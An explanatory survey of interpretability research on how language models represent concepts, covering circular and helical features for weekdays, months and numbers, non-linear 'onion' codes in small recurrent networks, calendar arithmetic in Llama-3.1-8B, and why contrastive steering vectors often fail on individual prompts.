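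For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick used 100 examples to fit one fixed vector that leads from the embedding of x to the unembedding vector of the final answer, as in a word analogy, and tested it on the rest. The better this vector worked, the less often the intermediate answer appeared. Differences in fit accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks in Llama 3 3B (r² = 0.65), and for 66% on average over five models. This suggests that models go directly from x to the final answer when a simple mapping connects them. With a full linear map in place of the fixed vector, the average fell to 53%, perhaps because 100 examples are too few to determine a large matrix.

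However, as with the linearity scores of Lu and colleagues, the fit may partly measure how similar a task's answers are to each other. Consistent with this, the fit for the second step, which has the same answers as the whole task, also predicted the route (r² = 0.51), while the fit for the first step did not (r² = 0.02).

Some of the apparent jumps may also pass through an intermediate answer that the method can't detect. It checks only for that answer's first token, in the form the model would use to output it. When Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the hidden states differently, the link between the fixed vector and the route was much weaker (r² = 0.30).

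## Which concepts need more than one direction?

The days of the week have an order but no end, because Monday follows Sunday. If a model placed them in order along a single direction, Monday and Sunday would lie furthest apart although they are neighbours. A circle avoids this problem. Seven days at equal distances around a circle of radius 1 have these coordinates:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
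|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| y | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

The dot product with (1, 0) gives x, which is the same for Tuesday and Sunday. The dot product with (0, 1) gives y, which increases from Saturday to Wednesday, but Friday's value lies between Sunday's and Monday's, and Thursday's lies between Monday's and Tuesday's. The dot product with any direction rises over one half of the circle and falls over the other, so it can't rise at every step from Monday to Sunday.

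Each of the two readings is linear, and together they identify the day. A linear probe can also name the day by taking the dot product of the hidden state with each day's point and choosing the day with the highest score. At Tuesday's point, Tuesday scores 1, Monday and Wednesday score 0.62, and the other days score less. A circle therefore refutes the claim that every feature has a single direction, but linear tools can still read it. Under the definition proposed by Lee and colleagues, the weekday is linear if its value is the pair (x, y), which an affine map recovers, but not if its value is a number from 1 to 7.

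### What makes two dimensions one feature

Any two unrelated features also give a pair of numbers, so a definition of a multi-dimensional feature has to exclude such pairs. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, a and b, that are either statistically independent or never active together. Their example of independent parts, where p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), is the latitude and longitude of a place. Parts are never active together when, for example, a model has one direction per breed of dog and each dog activates only one of them. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it in either way.

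On the weekday circle, x and y depend on each other however the axes are rotated. For example, x = 1 forces y to be 0. Real data rarely meet such definitions exactly, and even seven points placed perfectly on the circle would fail the second test, because a line through two of them separates those two from the rest. Engels and colleagues therefore used two graded scores. The first is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations (how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other). The second is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second.

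### Circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues searched for such features without choosing the concepts beforehand, by using the dictionaries of directions that sparse autoencoders learn. Two directions can describe every point on a circle, but nearly every input would need both to be active, and the training penalises active directions. An autoencoder with a large dictionary should instead learn many directions spread around the circle, so that each input needs only the few nearest to it. An autoencoder with ten directions did this in a test on artificial data.

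Neighbouring directions on a circle have high cosine similarity, so a clustering algorithm can group them. Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 dictionary directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters. They then reconstructed the hidden states from one cluster at a time and plotted the results along their principal components. Three of the roughly 500 clusters they inspected by eye showed weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. These three clusters also ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 by irreducibility score.

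In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the same approach found circles for weekdays and months. "Winter" fell between December and January, and "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday. In layer 30, phrases such as "very late on Monday" shifted the state towards the next day, and "very early" shifted it towards the previous one. The model can therefore use positions between the seven weekdays on the circle, which it would not need if the weekdays were seven separate labels.

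Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 clusters in Mistral 7B but found no other clear examples. They could not tell whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether the clustering missed them.

### Moving a day around the circle

To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues prompted them with simple calendar sums, such as which day comes two days after Monday. They used 49 problems about weekdays and 144 about months.

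| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has both circles but did only about as well as guessing, so a model can have the shape without being able to calculate with it.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues edited the hidden state to change the starting day. They reduced the states at the day's token to five principal components and fitted a linear probe that maps each state to its day's point on a circle. They then changed the state so that the probe's output was the point for another day, and replaced everything else in the state with its average over all prompts. The point's two coordinates were then the only information about the day left at that position.

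In the early layers, the edit changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components and leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged, probably because the rest still contained some information about the original day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token.

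The probe was fitted to a circle, so it might have imposed that shape on the data. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the edit in Mistral 7B with the plane that the autoencoder found. In layer 8, the new answer's score was on average 2.01 above the old one's after the edit, compared with 2.58 for the fitted probe. When they applied both layer-8 planes to layer 6, the difference was still 2.32 with the autoencoder's plane, while the fitted probe had almost no effect. The autoencoder had apparently found a plane that several layers share.

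Engels and colleagues also moved the state to points inside and outside the circle. In layer 5 of Mistral 7B, the answer depended on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day. The answers seem to form a circle too. One appeared at the last token in layer 25 after the researchers subtracted what the starting day and the number of days could each explain separately.

These edits are good evidence that the model can get the day from two coordinates. They are weaker evidence that it adds by rotating around the circle, because later layers could instead divide the plane into seven wedges, one for each day. Retests have since examined this question.

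### Numbers on a helix

Numbers differ from weekdays in that they keep growing, but their last digits repeat. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both patterns in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. After the first layer of GPT-J, the hidden states of the numbers 0 to 360 varied strongly with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For the numbers below 100, the first principal component also rose roughly in a straight line. They therefore modelled the state of a number a as a fixed matrix times the list

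[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A line and one circle form a helix, and here four circles share the line. For the number 37, the position on the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, 7, and the position on the circle with period 2 shows that the number is odd. The position along the line gives the approximate size.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers gave it an addition problem with one number changed, then replaced that number's hidden state with the one the helix predicts for the original number. The table shows how much this raised the score of the original problem's answer at the best layer. For comparison, it also shows the effect of inserting the original number's true hidden state, that state's nine largest principal components, or the prediction of a polynomial with as many terms as the helix.

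| Task | True state | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix did very well on addition and subtraction. It did worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the equation, so the number states must contain useful information that the helix leaves out. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, which makes it unlikely that the formula is flexible enough to fit anything. Removing the helix's dimensions harmed addition about as much as removing the whole state.

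In principle, a model could add numbers using a single direction that encodes their size. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the models use circles because this linear part of the representation is too noisy to tell 37 from 38. Their preliminary results indicate that GPT-J would be much less accurate if it relied on the linear part alone. Circles would help in the same way that decimal notation improves on a slide rule, because each digit needs to distinguish only ten values.

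### A spiral for the periodic table

Chemical elements also combine an atomic number that rises by one with each element and a group, or column of the periodic table, that repeats from row to row. Elements in the same group have similar properties. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, tested several arrangements of the first 50 elements in layer 20 of Llama 3.1 70B. For each arrangement, they fitted a linear map from the hidden states to the elements' positions. They then ran the map backwards to construct a state for a chosen element, inserted it into a prompt about atomic numbers, and recorded the model's answer.

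| Arrangement | Within 2 of the true number | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line by atomic number | 38% | 0.89 |
| Spiral, with the group as the angle | 70% | 0.76 |
| Spiral that widens with atomic number | 72% | 0.82 |
| Spiral with the angles shuffled | 20% | 0.64 |
| Widening spiral, prompts about plain numbers | 48% | −0.49 |

The shuffled spiral has as many coordinates as the real one, so the real spiral's advantage over the line does not come from the extra coordinates alone. But the line has the higher R², so its answers followed the true numbers more closely overall and it made fewer large errors. The spiral also got 48% within the limit when the prompts were about plain numbers, which have no chemical groups. With only 50 elements, the gap between 70% and 38% is 16 elements. The experiment supports some periodic structure, but is much weaker evidence for a spiral than the edits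 in GPT-J are for the number helix.

### Distances along a curve

Circles, helices and spirals are examples of representation manifolds, which are curves or surfaces in activation space along which a model arranges the values of one concept. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proposes a general theory of them, in which a feature is a set of values with a distance between each pair. For dates, the distance is the number of days between them, counted the shorter way around the year.

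One hypothesis is that each value of a concept has its own direction in activation space, and that the direction changes continuously with the value. If so, the representation must have the same basic form as the concept, though it may be bent or stretched. A timeline would be a curve with two ends, and a yearly cycle would be a closed loop.

The second hypothesis concerns nearby values. It holds that their cosine similarity depends only on their distance d, through some function g(d²) that falls as d grows from zero. For two vectors of length one, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 × cosine similarity. Since g(0) = 1, a short step of length d in the concept corresponds to a step of about

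√(−2g′(0)) × d

along the curve, where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero. If neighbouring values have a similarity of 0.98, for example, each step covers √0.04 = 0.2, and ten steps cover about 2. The factor is the same everywhere on the curve. Distances along it are therefore proportional to distances in the concept, even where the curve bends so much that a straight line between two points would be misleading.

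Modell and colleagues tested this on the years that Engels and colleagues found in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order (rank correlation above 0.99), but recent years were further apart than early ones. Distances fitted much better (correlation 0.99) when Modell and colleagues measured a year's position by log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is about 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910. They chose the scale after the simpler one had failed, so it needs testing on other models. In an OpenAI model that turns texts into vectors, the theory fitted dates well but colours only weakly. In both cases, they first had to reduce the vectors to a few principal components.

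In three dimensions, the circles formed by Mistral 7B's representations of weekdays and months also bend up and down, possibly because a bent curve lets linear operations compute more. For example, suppose z runs from 0 for the year 1900 to 1 for 2000. If the model stored only z, a dot product could rise or fall with the year but could not peak in the 1940s. If it also stored z², the dot product 0.9z − z² would peak at z = 0.45, which is 1945. Later layers could then respond to one decade with a single dot product.

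### Circles from word statistics

Training might also produce these shapes simply because of how words are distributed in text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the time between them. They proved that word vectors trained on such statistics must form a circle.

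With enough dimensions, the dot product of two word vectors matches how much more or less often than chance the two words occur together. Suppose this measure is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 0) for winter, (0, 1) for spring, (−1, 0) for summer and (0, −1) for autumn have these dot products, and they lie on a circle in calendar order. Any other solution is a rotated or mirrored copy of this one.

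In a larger table, the vectors contain waves of several speeds. If x is a month's position in the year, running from −1 to 1, its vector is, up to a common factor,

[a₁ cos(πx), a₁ sin(πx), a₂ cos(2πx), a₂ sin(2πx), …], where aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)).

This formula assumes that co-occurrence declines exponentially with distance, at a rate set by σ. The first pair of coordinates traces the circle, and the second pair goes around twice a year and is about half as large if σ = 1. A plot of the two largest components therefore shows a circle, while further components add ripples like those Modell and colleagues saw. Historical years have a beginning and an end, so they form an open curve with similar ripples.

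*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), an Anthropic study of how a language model breaks text into lines, also found rippled curves. The task requires counting characters, and according to Karkada and colleagues, the model uses such a curve to determine when to insert a line break.

The theory also explains why linear probes can read dates and coordinates from curved representations. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and the approximation improves with more waves. Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes for dates and places may therefore be adding up many coordinates of a curve, so their success doesn't show that a model stores a year as its position along one direction.

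The circle of months doesn't depend on months occurring together. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from a co-occurrence table of 25,000 words in Wikipedia, and the word vectors still placed the months in order around a circle. They left out May because it has other meanings. Thousands of other words carry information about the season, since words such as "ski" and "beach" appear more often near some months than others. The parallelograms of word analogies survive a similar deletion.

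*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (October 2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. It proves that if a set of changes, such as moving every month forward by one, leaves the co-occurrence statistics the same, then the structure of those changes determines which functions make up the word vectors. For months, this gives the circle again. For major and minor chords, where the changes are transposition and inversion, it gives the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of keys in music theory.

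The proofs cover word vectors, not transformers. Karkada and colleagues found close matches in the hidden states of language models, but those states also depend on context. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer. As with the geometry of categories, finding a circle is only weak evidence that the model calculates with it. This is consistent with GPT-2's failure at calendar sums.

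### A code that linear probes cannot read

A linear probe can recover the value from any of the shapes so far if it reads enough coordinates. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a code from which a linear probe cannot recover the value. The study used small recurrent networks called GRUs, which read one token at a time and keep everything they remember in a single hidden state. The networks had to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order.

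The smallest networks gave each symbol one direction and encoded its place in the sequence by the length of its vector. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. In a simple version with two symbols, A is +1, B is −1, and each symbol counts 0.4 times as much as the one before. The sequence A, B, B becomes

1 − 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.44.

The result is positive, so the first symbol is A. Subtracting its contribution leaves −0.56, so the second symbol is B. Adding back 0.4 leaves −0.16, so the third is also B. The method works because the later symbols together can never outweigh the current one.

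For sequences of two symbols, the values are −1.4 for BB, −0.6 for BA, 0.6 for AB and 1.4 for AA. A linear probe can recover the first symbol from the sign, but it can't recover the second, which alternates B, A, B, A as the value increases, so no single threshold separates the As from the Bs. The vectors still add, as Olah's definition of linearity requires, but their length encodes position rather than intensity, as it does in that definition.

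Csordás and colleagues trained three probes to recover the whole sequence from the final hidden state. The onion probe removes one symbol at a time, as in the example, while the other two predict all the symbols at once.

| Size of hidden state | Linear probe | Non-linear probe (MLP) | Onion probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1% | 2% | 92% |
| 64 | 1% | 4% | 97% |
| 128 | 31% | 55% | 100% |
| 256 | 89% | 98% | 100% |
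| 1,024 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary non-linear probe also failed on the smallest networks, so giving a monitor a more flexible probe would not necessarily have solved the problem. The probe needed to decode the symbols in the right order. The network does this when it repeats them, because it receives each symbol it has just produced as its next input. Its output layer is linear, but it only has to identify the outermost symbol at each step.

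Researchers confirmed the code by editing it. To change the symbol in one position, they subtracted its vector and added another symbol's, both scaled for that position. The network then produced the altered sequence in 83% of cases at size 48 and 87% at size 64. Replacing a separate linear subspace for each position never worked at these sizes, but it worked in 91% of cases at size 512 and nearly always at size 1,024.

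Lack of space seems to be one reason for the onion code. Giving each of 30 symbols its own direction in each of nine positions would require 270 directions, far more than 64 dimensions can hold without overlap. The onion code needs only 30. But networks of size 64 that did not receive their own output as input learned a different code, from which a linear probe recovered 89% of the sequences. The onion code therefore also depends on the network being able to remove one symbol at a time.

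This encoding suits tasks that need items in a fixed order, but it would be a poor way to store facts that a model may need in any order. Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs, but they suspect that transformers could learn something similar, since transformers also have to fit far more features into each hidden state than it has dimensions.

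## Do models compute with circles and other curved shapes?

Karkada and colleagues showed that word statistics alone can arrange the months in a circle, so a circle in a model's hidden states may be a by-product of its training text. Researchers can test whether it is more than that in two ways. First, they can check whether natural inputs produce hidden states between the known points. If the weekday circle represents time on a continuous scale, some texts should produce hidden states between Monday and Tuesday. Second, they can check whether the model uses the circle in its computation. If a model adds months by moving around the circle, the circle should be present where the addition happens.

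A shape can fail one test and pass the other, because a model could calculate with seven separate points or have a continuous curve that it never uses.

### A circle that saves space

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) produced a circular arrangement of the months in a network that does no calendar arithmetic. The network received a list showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage from Wikipedia. It had to compress the list into 1,000 numbers and then reconstruct it.

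In this network, the vector for "Christmas" pointed roughly the same way as the one for "December". When both words appeared in a passage, each raised the other's score, which made both easier to reconstruct. When all twelve months appeared, their vectors pointed in all directions around the circle and nearly cancelled out, so the network didn't wrongly add "Christmas". The circle therefore helped the network save space. When the researchers gave the network more dimensions, the month vectors became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

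Prieto and colleagues also trained small networks on two tasks for which a shape is useful. One was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The other was finding the direction from one American city to another. No pair of numbers or cities appeared twice, so correlations between inputs could not have produced a shape. The networks still developed circles for the numbers and a map for the cities. The table shows their accuracy after the researchers removed either these shapes or everything else from the vectors.

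| Task | Unchanged | Only the shape kept | Only the shape removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions between cities | 98% | 93% | 22% |
| Modular addition | 100% | 94% | 3% |

These networks clearly compute with their shapes. The question is whether a large language model does the same with its calendar circles.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". Llama adds six to eight, the number for August, gets 14, and then converts 14 to February. A model that used the month circle could instead start at August and make half a turn to February.

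To find where this happens, the researchers looked for small subspaces of the hidden state that contain one part of the problem, such as the starting month. They tested each subspace by copying its contents from one prompt into another. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce "December".

Just before the layer 18 MLP, swapping either the starting point or the number of steps alone at the prompt's last token worked in 93% to 99% of cases for months, weekdays and hours. Just after that MLP, swapping the starting month mostly failed, but swapping the answer worked. This MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs.

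Feucht and colleagues then copied states between calendar questions and ordinary sums. When they copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Across many such sums, it gave the expected month about as often as it answers month questions correctly without intervention.

In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" made the model complete an unrelated sum with 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of these interventions produced the expected number or that number plus 100, and none produced a month. Copying from month questions with sums of 3 and 15 also produced different numbers, although the answer to both questions is March. A circle of twelve months has only one point for March, so it could not distinguish the two sums.

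The model's mistakes also suggest ordinary addition. It correctly answered every month question with a sum of 12 or less, but only 68% of those with sums from 13 to 24 and 31% of those with larger sums. If it rotated around the circle, passing December should make no difference. In 63% of the interventions using month questions the model had got wrong, the copied state still produced the correct sum, so the error in those cases came from converting the sum to a month.

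### The neurons that add

Llama uses circles for this addition, but their periods fit the decimal system rather than the calendar. Kantamneni and Tegmark had already found such circles in the representations of numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums to read positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the probes also worked on the calendar questions. The sums 2 and 14 would both lie at 60° on a circle with period 12, but they lie at 72° and 144° on a circle with period 10.

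Adding two angles requires multiplication, since

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

Each neuron in Llama's MLPs computes two linear projections of the hidden state, applies a non-linear function to one, and multiplies the two together. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP, whose outputs have a large component in the subspace for the sum. In the questions about hours, 17 of these neurons had one projection that depended mainly on the starting hour and another that depended mainly on the number of hours to add.

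Each of the 28 neurons works with one period. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the period-5 neurons add up to a vector that points to 2, the remainder when the sum, 22, is divided by 5. Neurons with other periods give other remainders, and together the remainders identify the sum.

To test how much these neurons matter, the researchers switched off either the 28 neurons or all the others in the same MLP. The calendar questions in this table cover at most one full cycle, such as 12 months.

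| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 left on | The 28 switched off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Ordinary sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's effect, but the model still performs well above chance without them, so other parts must contribute. Moving the hidden state along the decimal circles also changed the answers as predicted on average, but only after the researchers enlarged the circles tenfold, and it failed on some prompts.

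The evidence is less consistent for weekdays. One experiment fitted best with Monday numbered 5, and another with Saturday numbered 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues are confident that the same neurons are involved, but do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days. They studied only one model and did not test questions that require counting backwards.

### What the calendar circle still does

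Feucht and colleagues could find the calendar circle throughout the network at the token for the starting day or month. At the last token, where the addition happens, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already combined the inputs. The model thus seems to use the circle to represent the starting point and later the answer, but to do the addition with numbers.

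This account also fits the experiments of Engels and colleagues, who moved the starting day around the circle at the day's token. The answer would change the same way whether the model then rotated around the circle or converted the new day to a number and added to it.

A model can therefore contain a shape that is linearly readable and can change the output when edited, without computing with it. The circle might still help the model convert 14 to February, but Feucht and colleagues did not analyse that step.

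### The space between Monday and Tuesday

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether positions between the weekdays carry any meaning in a model. They averaged the hidden states for each day and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then took sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and moved the weekday token's hidden state along this curve at a constant speed.

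When they did this at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, the output changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. The same movement at layer 28 changed the output more smoothly.

They also used the Jacobian to measure how sensitive the state at layer 28 is to small changes at layer 2. Sensitivity was lowest in seven regions, each centred on a weekday. These regions extended inwards and outwards from the curve like the spokes of a wheel.

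Earlier work found that the states a model produces naturally often lie in regions of low sensitivity. High sensitivity between the days may therefore mean that the model rarely produces those states. Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how reliable this sign is. The size of the effect also depends on the direction of the change. For changes along the curve, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive between days as at the days themselves, but for changes in all directions combined, the ratio was only 1.12. The two ratios were 6.7 and 1.30 for Mistral 7B, and 1.3 and 1.01 for GPT-2 XL, which showed little sign of spokes.

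A more direct test is to look for inputs that fill the gaps between days, such as the time of day. Neighbouring days lie 44° to 60° apart, so on a continuous timeline, times from early morning to late evening should spread across most of that gap. But in sentences that gave a clock time and a day, the time shifted the state by at most 6.3°. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", shifted it by similar amounts.

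The model represents clock time in a direction almost perpendicular to the plane of the weekday circle. Gupta and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the state halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). They also made an equally large change along the direction from early to late, with its component along the curve removed. This made the predicted time up to 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

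Even when a sentence pointed equally to two days, the state stayed close to one day's spoke instead of falling in the gap between spokes, though it moved towards the centre of the circle. This was clear only for days at least two apart, because the spokes of neighbouring days are too close to separate well.

Gupta and colleagues also examined natural text, using 32,799 excerpts from web pages that they had not used to find the plane of the circle. Each excerpt was 16 tokens long and ended with a weekday. At first, the gaps between days did not look empty, because the typical scatter within a day was 0.65 times the circle's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 times the radius apart.

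However, this scatter could come from contexts that shift all seven days together. To check, the researchers replaced the final word of each excerpt with each day of the week in turn and subtracted the average of the seven resulting states from each. The scatter fell to 0.23 and the days formed seven distinct clusters, so context had mostly shifted the whole circle without changing the days' positions on it.

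This is good evidence that ordinary mentions of a weekday do not fill the gaps. But every excerpt named one day, so the test could miss texts that suggest a time between two days without naming either.

The result may not apply to concepts that vary continuously. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) tested vision-language models on pictures that gradually changed from yellow to red or from a standing man to a lying one. The representations of the intermediate pictures fell between those of the two endpoints and followed a straight line when projected onto the plane of the two concepts.

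### How layer and prompt change the result

The earlier case for a continuous circle rested partly on a finding by Engels and colleagues that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift the state towards the previous day. They also noted that without such phrases, no states lay between neighbouring days. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts, but the comparison with phrases like "notably dusty" makes them much weaker evidence that the circle encodes time.

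Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) provided the other evidence in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They found that the output changed smoothly when they moved states along a fitted curve. But they did this at layer 28, at the last token of questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", where the next word is the answer and about 74% of the predicted probability falls on weekday names. In the sentences Gupta and colleagues used for their main test, only 2% of the probability fell on weekday names at the point where they measured the output.

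Gupta and colleagues repeated their test on these questions. Moving the state at the weekday's token in layer 2 again produced stepwise changes, while moving it at the last token in layer 28 produced smooth ones. The disagreement therefore depends more on where the researchers change the state than on the difference in wording.

Smooth changes near the output are weak evidence of a continuous representation. Suppose moving along the curve steadily lowers Monday's score from 2 points above Tuesday's to 2 points below it. If these two days are the only options, softmax lowers Monday's probability from 88% through 50% to 12%. The probability changes smoothly even if no natural text produces the states in between.

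Steps from an early layer are also ambiguous, because the representation may consist of seven separate states, or later layers may sort a continuous scale into seven days. The tests with clock times and natural text therefore provide better evidence about the gaps than the steps do.

### A test that could settle more

The studies by Feucht, Gupta and Wurgaft and their colleagues all used Llama-3.1-8B, so researchers could test their claims in a single experiment. In the question about six months after August, they could gradually move the state for "August" towards "September" at an early layer, then read both the sum at layer 18 and the final answer. If the sum rose smoothly from 14 to 15, the model would be using positions between the months when it adds. If the sum stayed at 14 and then jumped to 15, the model would be converting the state to a single month before adding.

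Running the same experiment at every layer, at both the month's token and the last token, could separate the effect of the layer from that of the position. The experiment should also include equally large changes in unrelated directions and questions that require counting backwards.

A continuous concept such as temperature would be a useful comparison. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a way to make this comparison in the same model, by averaging the states for successive temperature ranges and moving in small increments from one average to the next. If the output also changed in steps centred on these averages, the steps for weekdays would be much weaker evidence that the model represents the days as separate states.

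## When do steering vectors fail?

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding the same vector, called a steering vector, to its hidden states for every prompt. One common method, contrastive activation addition, makes this vector by averaging the differences in hidden states between pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the answer shows the behaviour.

For example, one question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. To build a vector for short-sighted choices, researchers end one copy of the question with the letter of the immediate payment and another copy with the letter of the later one. They save the hidden state at that letter, after a middle layer. If a⁺ᵢ and a⁻ᵢ are the two states for pair i, the steering vector over n pairs is

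s = (1/n) Σ (a⁺ᵢ − a⁻ᵢ).

While the model runs, they add λs to the hidden state at the same layer. The number λ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative λ should suppress the behaviour.

This method assumes that the behaviour has one direction, that the direction is the same for every prompt and throughout a conversation, and that adding more of the vector has a larger effect. Adding λs can change the model's output scores by different amounts on different prompts because the later layers aren't linear.

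### Prompts that move the wrong way

Early studies mostly reported average effects. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured effects on individual prompts, using 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy and two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. For each prompt, they calculated the model's score for the answer that shows the trait minus its score for the other answer, at seven doses λ from −1.5 to 1.5. Steerability is the slope of a line fitted to these seven differences. A slope of 2 means that raising λ by 1 multiplies the odds of the answer that shows the trait by about 7.

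Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and some were negative. In several datasets, steering shifted the scores away from the desired answer for nearly half of the prompts. The slope measures only the scores, so the model's chosen answer did not necessarily change in these cases.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had randomised which option was A and which was B, so averaging should have removed any preference for a letter. Yet some vectors worked better when the desired answer was B, and others when it was A. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the score of "B" and 0.5 to whichever answer shows the trait. Relative to the other answer, the desired answer gains 1.5 when it is B and loses 0.5 when it is A. The average gain of 0.5 suggests that the vector works, although it has the wrong effect on half of the prompts. But in many datasets, the format explained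 only a small part of the variation.

Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other. Most vectors also kept working when Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, but their effects were weaker on average. They transferred best between settings in which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This limits their usefulness, because developers often want to produce behaviour that the model would not otherwise show.

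### What predicts a failure

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found reversed effects on about a third of prompts across 36 similar datasets, again with Llama-2-7B. The share ranged from 3% to 50% by dataset. A longer study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), examined two properties of the training pairs that predict these failures.

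One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between s and the individual differences. If two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each. If they give (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, because averaging cancels the larger component of each difference.

The other is separability, which measures how far apart the positive and negative states lie along s. With m⁺ and m⁻ for the average positions of the two groups and v⁺ and v⁻ for their variances, it is

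d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((v⁺ + v⁻)/2).

If the averages are 2 apart and both variances are 0.25, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With the same averages but variances of 4, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap a lot.

Higher values of either measure were associated with larger effects and fewer reversed prompts. In the six most steerable datasets, 9.5% to 22.5% of prompts moved the wrong way, compared with around half in the six least steerable. The more steerable datasets also had larger differences between paired states. Since λ = 1 adds the whole average difference, some of the larger effects may come from adding a larger vector, but that alone would not explain why fewer prompts were reversed.

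More data would probably not have helped much, because 100 pairs usually gave nearly the same vector as 500. Changing the training prompts didn't help either. Braun and colleagues tried seven types of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. Cosine similarities between the resulting vectors were as low as 0.07, partly because they recorded the model's state at the answer letter for some types and before it for others. Even so, the vectors tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

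Braun also found that a trained linear classifier could separate the positive and negative states even in datasets that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that a good direction existed and that averaging had missed it, because the classifier was tested on the same 1,000 states it was trained on. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points, however they are labelled.

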